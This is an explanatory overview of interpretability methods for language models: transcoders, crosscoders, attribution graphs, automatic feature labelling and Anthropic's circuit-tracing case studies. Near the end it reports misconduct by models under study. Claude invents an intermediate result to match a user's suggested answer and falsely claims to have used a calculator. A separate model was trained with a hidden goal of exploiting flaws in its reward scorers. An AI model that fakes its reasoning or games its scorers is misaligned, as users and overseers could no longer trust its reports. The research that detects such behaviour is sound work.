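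### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, point to one reason why a transcoder may imitate an MLP poorly. With 32 active features, a transcoder can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, whereas an MLP can usually respond along many more. Their solution, the skip transcoder, adds a direct linear path from input to output:

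$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_d\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_d.$$

The skip matrix can handle the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, and the features can specialise in the rest. The EleutherAI team replaced MLP outputs with those of SAEs and transcoders and measured the percentage increase in the language model's loss. They did not test plain transcoders on the larger models.

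| Model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did best in every row. Their features also had better explanations. In Pythia-160M with 32 active features, a language model using the explanations to predict whether a text activated a feature was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 70.2% for SAEs. Plain transcoders scored 78.7%, so most of this gain came from predicting the MLP's output rather than from the skip path. Average explanation scores alone are weak evidence, as the experiments with random models showed, but here all the dictionaries came from the same trained model. Feature absorption was about as common as in SAEs, which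 makes sense because the sparsity rule was the same.

The skip path complicates circuit tracing because part of the MLP's computation passes through a matrix with no features to label. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting that matrix to future work. They expected skip transcoders' lower error to give better circuits, but ran no circuit experiments.

### Do transcoders reproduce MLPs better than SAEs?

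Studies disagree about whether plain transcoders are as accurate as SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, measuring how much the loss rose at different levels of sparsity. Transcoders did as well or better on all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, because computing power was limited, the team tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs. In EleutherAI's results, plain transcoders did worse than SAEs in both comparisons. But those transcoders may not have trained well, because they did worse with 64 active features than with 32, and having more active features should make the task easier.

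In a small blind test, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder and SAE features about equally easy to interpret. They examined 50 features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

*DifFRACT* (2026) reports that transcoders were comparable to or slightly better than SAEs in all six places tested in FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generating model. This is one of the fairer comparisons because both kinds of dictionary had the same architecture and training set-up, but the result may not carry over to language models.

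*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports the largest advantage for transcoders. The researchers trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on a token. The MLP's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, so they could check whether a dictionary had recovered the right ones. The transcoder had a normalised error of 0.010, against 0.038 for the SAE. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training.

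This MLP has almost exactly the form of a transcoder, so a transcoder with the right weights could copy it perfectly. The SAE, by contrast, had to infer which neurons produced a sum of overlapping vectors. An ordinary MLP does not match a transcoder this closely, so the result is little evidence of how accurate transcoders are on ordinary MLPs. It does show that a transcoder recovers the true vectors only approximately, even under ideal conditions.

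Accuracy therefore does not settle the choice between transcoders and SAEs for ordinary language models. The better reason to use transcoders for circuits is that part of each connection between their features is the same for every prompt. An SAE remains the more natural tool for monitoring the residual stream, where there is no MLP to imitate.

### Features shared across layers

Another drawback of per-layer dictionaries is duplication. Information in the residual stream often persists for many layers, and each layer's SAE may learn its own feature for it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which a model combines two features into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs would produce 13 features where the computation needs only three. Most of the 13 would be copies, and many of the edges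 between them would only show that a feature is still present.

Their solution, the crosscoder, has one set of features for several layers. In its basic form, it reads the activations $a^l$ of all the layers together and reconstructs each of them from the same strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^l a^l + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W_d^l f + b_d^l.$$

A feature has a separate direction $d_i^l$ for each layer, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present there. The loss is

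$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|a^l - \hat{a}^l\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_l \|d_i^l\|_2.$$

The penalty increases in proportion to the length of a feature's direction in each layer it writes to, so training favors features that write only to the layers where they are needed.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, so the layers shared much of their structure. But it needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually before and after it. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, even while the features remained strong. The dictionary that Yun and colleagues trained for all layers in 2021 could not capture this drift, because it gave each feature the same direction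 in every layer.

Crosscoders can also be trained on activations from two models, instead of several layers of one model, to find how the models differ. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to be polysemantic and active on many tokens, which makes the differences hard to interpret.

The basic crosscoder is unsuitable for tracing causes because its features can read from a late layer and write to an early one, whereas the model computes its layers in order. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried versions in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. If these features predict MLP outputs instead of reconstructing the residual stream, the result is a cross-layer transcoder. A graph can then connect a feature in layer 1 directly to one in layer 10, without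 copies of the first feature in the layers between. Lindsey and colleagues warned that this direct connection probably differs from the causal steps in the model, which may have used those layers to maintain or change the feature.

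## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph describes how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes are tokens, features and reconstruction errors, and its edges measure how much each node contributed to later features and to the candidates for the next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out Anthropic's version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The core calculation is the one Dunefsky and colleagues had used with per-layer transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each MLP. The main additions are features that write to several layers, error nodes, and pruning that takes the whole graph into account.

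### Training the cross-layer transcoder

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that enters the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the vector that this MLP adds to the stream. The CLT computes its feature strengths $a^\ell$ in that layer, and its prediction $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the MLP's output, as

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

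Each feature has one detector, in its own layer, and a separate direction for each layer it writes to. In a ten-layer model, a feature in layer 3 has eight directions, one for each layer from 3 to 10. The prediction for layer 5 is the sum of what the features in layers 1 to 5 write there, so the features in all layers have to be trained together.

Training lowers the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

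$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

Here $\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's directions. Including it serves the same purpose as fixing the length of an SAE's directions at 1. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If $c$ times the length is 1, a strength of 0.1 gives about 0.1, a strength of 3 gives 0.995, and a strength of 6 gives barely more. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features and, unlike the L1 penalty, does little to shrink strong ones.

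Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to several layers, which avoids the duplicate features that clutter per-layer graphs. Some of these duplicates arise because the residual stream in many models grows in norm from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so information from early layers fades unless later layers write it again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the per-layer graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features appeared only in layer 1 and connected directly to later nodes. On an analogy about capitals, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

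Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer places where one missing feature can break the chain. But they can also hide steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph leaves it out.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
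|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Features active per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The CLT for Haiku has three times as many features, and more of them are active, yet its error is nearly twice as large. Graphs for Haiku therefore start with more of the computation unexplained.

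Ameisen and colleagues also used Claude to test whether the features were interpretable. In one test, Claude saw the texts that most strongly activated each of two features and guessed which one a new text had activated. In the other, it saw two prompts that differed in one respect and guessed which one had activated a given feature. CLT features scored higher than per-layer features, and both scored well above neurons.

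A CLT takes a lot of compute to train because it writes to so many layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a graphics processor common in AI training. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimate about 3,800 hours for a CLT with 5 million features, trained on three times as much text. However, a CLT needs fewer features than per-layer transcoders to reach a given quality, and with equal training compute it matched them on some measures and did better on others.

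### Replacing the MLPs

Once trained, the CLT can replace all the MLPs at once. The resulting replacement model computes each layer's feature strengths from the input to that layer's MLP, and it uses the CLT's prediction in place of the MLP's true output. Attention works as before.

With the largest CLT for the research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial predictions. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to guess.

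The mismatches arise partly because errors accumulate. The CLT was trained on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model, errors in earlier layers alter the residual stream that later layers receive. By the last layers, the features' input vectors may be unlike any in their training data.

A model that matches the output of the original half the time is of limited use for explaining a particular answer, because it may give a different one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study.

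### Making the copy exact for one prompt

To build it, they run the original model on the prompt and record three things: its attention patterns, the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream, and the true output of every MLP. An attention pattern is the set of weights that a head gives to earlier tokens. The local replacement model uses the recorded attention patterns and scaling numbers instead of computing its own. At every token and layer, it also adds the part of the MLP's output that the CLT missed:

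$$\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell.$$

All the local replacement model's activations and its output now match the original model's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match regardless of the CLT's quality. Even if no feature were active, $\varepsilon^\ell$ would equal the MLP's whole output, and the match would still be exact. The CLT's quality depends on how much of the computation passes through features and how much comes from the errors.

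Freezing the attention patterns and scaling numbers also makes the connections between features linear. If a head's weight on an earlier token is fixed at 0.5, doubling a feature's strength at that token doubles its effect through the head. In the original model, the stronger feature might also raise the weight to 0.8, which would more than triple the effect. Scaling is also nonlinear in the original model, because the number by which a layer divides the stream depends on everything in the stream. With both fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each feature applies to its own reading.

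Like the circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, the graph cannot show why a head attended to a particular token. The copy is also accurate only near the prompt it was built for. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node:

- Output nodes stand for candidates for the next token. Ameisen and colleagues include enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.
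- Feature nodes stand for the features that are active on the prompt, with a separate node for each token where a feature is active.
- Token nodes stand for the vectors with which the prompt's tokens enter the model.
- Error nodes stand for the vectors $\varepsilon^\ell$, one for each token and layer. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method does not trace what caused an error.

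An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$ that comes later in the computation. For a source feature, its value is the source's strength times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{T} J^{\ell}\, v_t.$$

The vector $d_s^\ell$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $v_t$ is the target's detector. The matrix $J^\ell$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's token at layer $\ell$ to where the target reads. It adds up every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, and leaves out routes through the MLPs. The sum over $\ell$ covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. When source and target are on the same token and no attention head is involved, the weight is a dot product between the source's directions and the target's detector,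 as in the graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. A source feature in layer 2 has a strength of 3, and the target is in layer 5. The source's directions at layers 2, 3 and 4 contribute 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05 to the weight, which is therefore 0.4. An error node also feeds the target, and the target's detector has a bias of −0.5. (The encoder equation in *Circuit Tracing* has no bias, but those of many transcoders do.)

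| Input to the target | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Source feature | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | | 0.3 |
| Bias | | −0.5 |
| Total before the threshold | | 1.0 |

The total is the target's pre-activation. If the threshold is 0.6, the target is active with a strength of 1.0. Features supply 1.2 of the 1.5 that arrives along edges (80%), and the other 20% comes from a source with no interpretation. The bias does not count towards this share because it is the same on every prompt.

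The edges account exactly for the target's reading, but they do not directly give the effect of a large change. If the source's strength fell from 3 to 1.5, its contribution would drop by 0.6, leaving the target's reading at 0.4. That is below the threshold, so the target would switch off and its strength would fall from 1.0 to 0.

An edge between CLT features needs only one prompt and is exact within the local replacement model, unlike the edges that Marks, Rager and colleagues estimated. The approximation lies instead in assuming that the CLT's features perform the same computation as the MLPs.

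Computing a graph takes one backward pass for each target, which gives the edges to that target from all possible sources. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and trace back only from the nodes that seem most influential so far.

### Influence, pruning and two scores

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the part worth reading, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total arriving at the same target, so that the shares entering each node add up to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

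$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers paths with one edge, the second covers paths with two, and so on. A path's influence is the product of the shares along it. If there are several output nodes, the calculation weights each by its probability.

Suppose the example above is part of a very small graph with one output node. The output node gets 50% of its input from the target feature, 30% directly from the source feature and 20% from a second error node. As before, the target gets 80% of its input from the source and 20% from its own error node. The source gets all of its input from one token. The target's influence on the output is 0.5. The source has an influence of $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7$, and the token has the same influence. The target's error node has an influence of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and the second error node has 0.2.

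Two scores summarise how much of such a graph has an interpretation. The replacement score is the share of the total path strength that starts at a token and reaches the output through features, instead of starting at an error node. Here it is $0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.70$. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or features and averages these shares, giving influential nodes more weight. The output counts with a weight of 1, the source with 0.7 and the target with 0.5:

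$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 0.86.$$

Completeness gives partial credit to a path that starts at an error node but whose last steps are clear, while the replacement score gives it none.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a graph of the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", for dictionaries with 10 million features in total:

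| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries explain almost the same share of each step, but the CLT explains far more whole paths. Path length probably accounts for much of the difference. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence would pass entirely through features over two steps, and 41% over four.

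These scores are for one prompt. Over 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues report that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved graphs more than any other change, and that adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns. They also built graphs from neurons, setting activations below a threshold to zero, but published those results as curves without numerical scores. Neurons did clearly worse than either kind of transcoder on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, and a threshold high enough to make neurons interpretable damaged the model's behaviour more than a transcoder did. That result may not hold for every model, since Tigges, Kowal and colleagues later removed most of the neuron activations in a much larger model with little damage.

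Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. A second step does the same for the edges between the remaining nodes, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For a prompt about a made-up organisation with the acronym IASG, different node thresholds gave these graphs:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
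|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls because discarded nodes count as errors here. The default, which Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand, is a compromise. Going from 236 nodes to 55 makes the graph much easier to read but reduces its completeness by about a fifth.

Influence measures the size of a contribution, not its direction, so a feature that strongly suppresses the output can rank as high as one that promotes it. The individual edges keep their signs, so a reader can still check the direction there.

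### Labels and supernodes

A pruned graph is hard to interpret until someone labels its features. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Input features, which respond to particular words, and output features, which promote particular tokens, are usually the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

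Human labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, where they could check a feature against every sum of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on ordinary text. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes elsewhere are likely to go unnoticed.

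Several features often play nearly the same role in a graph. The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases or contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers combine them into one supernode. Other supernodes stand for "say D in second place" or "say DAG". The simplified diagram has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter.

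Researchers use their judgement to decide which features to group into a supernode. They might group features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the supernode for his name includes a polysemantic feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by how similar their directions or edges were, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

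Published supernode diagrams also leave out many nodes that survived pruning, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a sum. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams for completeness, so the scores for a full graph do not apply to the simplified diagram drawn from it.

### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the CLT may compute the same MLP outputs differently. To test it, researchers change some features' strengths in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

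Changing a feature is harder when it writes to several layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and the layer-2 output in the original model affects the layer-3 output. Adding the feature's directions at both layers would then count part of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a range of layers, calculating in advance what the MLP outputs in that range should be after the change, and holding them at those values. The original model computes everything after the range as usual, except that its attention patterns stay fixed.

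With attention fixed, a direct edge will almost always test as predicted, because the test repeats the same linear calculation. The effects further along the graph are more informative. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, so the useful result is whether C and the word also respond.

For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the feature strengths in one supernode at a time. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "say DA". The supernode for "say A in third place" contains only one feature. Reversing its sign had little effect on the output, but multiplying its strength by −5 changed the output.

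A weakness of these tests is that they need such large changes. Setting a feature to zero often barely changes the output, so the researchers choose the size of the change by trial and error. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanisms, and that whatever the CLT missed still supports the original answer. They also change several features at once and usually report the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Because the researchers can adjust so much, these tests can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the right direction, but they are poor evidence for the exact size of an edge.

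A more systematic test covered 20 prompts and removed every feature in each graph in turn. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect of removing it on the output better than its strength or its direct edge to the output did. Between pairs of features, influence in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the same order, so the graphs ranked effects fairly well.

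Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original and local replacement models and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but differed noticeably in size, and the differences grew over the following layers. Predictions are therefore more reliable for nearby features than for features many layers away.

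### From hand labelling to automatic labelling

An experienced researcher needs about two hours to work through the attribution graph for one prompt, according to an estimate cited by Birardi and Paulo (2025) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. At that rate, a study of a thousand prompts would take one person about a year of full-time work. Birardi and Paulo write that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B usually has between 600 and 5,000 features.

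Software has automated much of the other work. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs for models with existing transcoders, displays them in a browser, and runs interventions. According to Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing*, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it through the company's fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Neuronpedia also generates and hosts graphs. Outside researchers have begun to check the method. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that CLTs uncovered interesting structure with limited human guidance, though the results hinted that CLTs might break up a computation differently from other methods.

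Birardi and Paulo set out to automate the grouping of features. They start from the idea that one prompt is rarely enough to tell what a feature does. For example, in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a feature active on "is" might respond to that word or promote whatever comes next. Their method, probe prompting, has a language model write four or five other prompts that arrange the same concepts differently, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then records where in each prompt every feature is most active.

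Fixed rules sort the features into four roles:

- features that respond to the same content word every time, such as "Texas"
- features that respond to a small family of related words
- features that are active across much of the prompt, which seem to represent a relationship
- features in the later half of the model that respond to words like "is" or "the" just before a particular content word, which seem to promote that word

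Features with the same role and name form a supernode. One feature in layer 20 was most active on "is" in the original prompt, but across the other prompts it responded to "is", "the" and "as" whenever "capital" was about to follow, so its name under the rules is "Say (capital)". Each decision depends on a stated threshold, so a researcher can check and change it.

Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups by trying to make the model answer a question about one state with the capital of another. They suppressed the supernodes for the first state, its city and its capital, and amplified those for the second. They did not freeze attention, which makes the test harder to pass, because with frozen attention part of the result follows from the set-up.

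Large changes to many features might alter an answer regardless of what the features mean, so the test needs controls. One control changed the same number of features in each layer, chosen at random from outside the relevant supernodes. The other changed the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, up to the same total influence. The table shows how often each method produced the intended answer.

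| Subject of the question | Pairs tested | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did better in every subject, so the number of features changed and the influence of those features cannot fully explain the groups' success. This is stronger evidence for a label than its score for predicting activations, because Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that such scores can be high even in an untrained network.

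These percentages are best cases. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched for a better strength if the default failed, and counted the best result. Someone who had to choose one combination in advance would probably succeed less often. The random control used the same search over strengths but had only three sets of features, a difference too small to explain the 72-point gap. The method was also developed on questions about state capitals, and its success varied widely on the other subjects.

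Human labels were available only for the Dallas prompt's graph, so probe prompting could be compared with human grouping only there. The human annotators put 21 features into five supernodes, while probe prompting put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight. Probe prompting reached a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human version. Higher scores would be expected from including over twenty times as many features, so they aren't evidence that the grouping is better.

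Changing the model's answers is a more useful test here. Birardi and Paulo took questions about the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and 38 with the human ones. It worked for none with the random control and for at most six with the most influential features. The two kinds of label therefore worked about equally well, but the human labels covered only the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin that the researchers amplified. The automatic method supplied the features to suppress in both cases.

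All four subjects involve named things and a fixed chain of two facts, which suits rules for naming features after words in the prompt. It is less clear how well the rules would work on a graph for a refusal or a line of poetry, where the important features may not correspond to any single word. Changing an answer also doesn't test the edges between supernodes, so a person still has to check whether the graph has the steps in the right order.

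Labelling every feature in a CLT would also waste effort, because most are irrelevant to the behaviour under study. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* describes a framework that reverses the usual order by first removing the features that matter little for a chosen behaviour, then having a language model explain only the rest. The framework measures how well the pruned CLT preserves the behaviour and how good the explanations are, so researchers can see whether a smaller set of features is also easier to interpret.

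## What circuit tracing has found in Claude and in open models

Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* alongside *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method in ten case studies, nearly all of them on Claude 3.5 Haiku and its cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight, so the rate for ordinary conversations could be quite different. The published cases come from the successful quarter, and even in these the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

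In each case they labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer, one that first identifies the state as Texas and one that repeats an association between Dallas and Austin from the training text. In the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then raise the score of "Austin", partly through features specific to that word. In the shorter route, the Dallas features raise the score of "Austin" directly.

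Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strengths. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote capitals, and Claude's completions were the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the completions were no longer capitals.

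The researchers also replaced the middle step, Texas, with California. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the one capital that matches the inserted state, especially as the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked for other places, although those that are not US states needed stronger changes. The swaps show that Claude can use the state to find the capital, but not how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much came directly from Dallas.

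### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

For the second case, the researchers asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced back from "rabbit" and found important features at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted the word itself. The researchers had expected Claude to choose the last word only when it reached the end of the line, by combining features for the rhyme with features for the meaning.

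If these features act as a plan, changing them should change the line. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from another poem, trying this edit at each token in turn. The edit affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which promote phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

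Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, Claude normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", so the inserted word overrode the rhyme.

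This is good evidence that features at the line break can determine the last word and shape the line that leads to it. It is less clear how often Claude plans on its own, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Declining to answer by default

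When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it has no definite record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards plausible guesses, so later training must have taught the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant.

In the graph for the apology, a group of "can't answer" features contributes the most. They receive input from features active in almost any conversation with the assistant, which suggests Claude declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

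To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for Batkin, and Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also needed strengths well above those in the original prompts. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

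The same features help explain one of Claude's errors. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the features for known people and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. These features were not active for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors, and Claude declined to name a paper by him. Claude therefore seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer. This accounts for hallucinations in which the model recognises the subject but doesn't know the fact.

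### A calculation that starts from the user's answer

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the written steps may not match its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply the result by 5. Claude cannot compute this cosine directly. In the prompt, the user also said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which equals 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph shows that the 0.8 came from the 4 in the user's hint and the 5 in the next step of the calculation. Claude had divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755, so a reader could easily mistake 0.8 for an honest approximation.

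Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the answer the user had suggested. For a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude taking the square root of 64. Claude reached the correct answer to that problem whatever the hint was, although it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

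Changing the hint is enough to show that Claude's answer depends on it, without any access to the model's features. The graph also shows how the hint produces the false intermediate step, but not why Claude used the hint, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, so the case provides little evidence of how well the method would work for an auditor without one.

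In a third example, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but this is weaker evidence of guessing because the CLT may have missed the computation.

### A hidden goal and a late refusal

Two other cases bear more directly on safety. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. To study this model, they trained a CLT with 10 million features, using no chat text. One feature responded almost exclusively to documents about these flaws. Yet when the researchers tested 100 short questions and statements, the feature was active for all of them in the chat format and for only one without it. Training had apparently tied the hidden goal of exploiting the flaws to the role of assistant, whatever the conversation was about.

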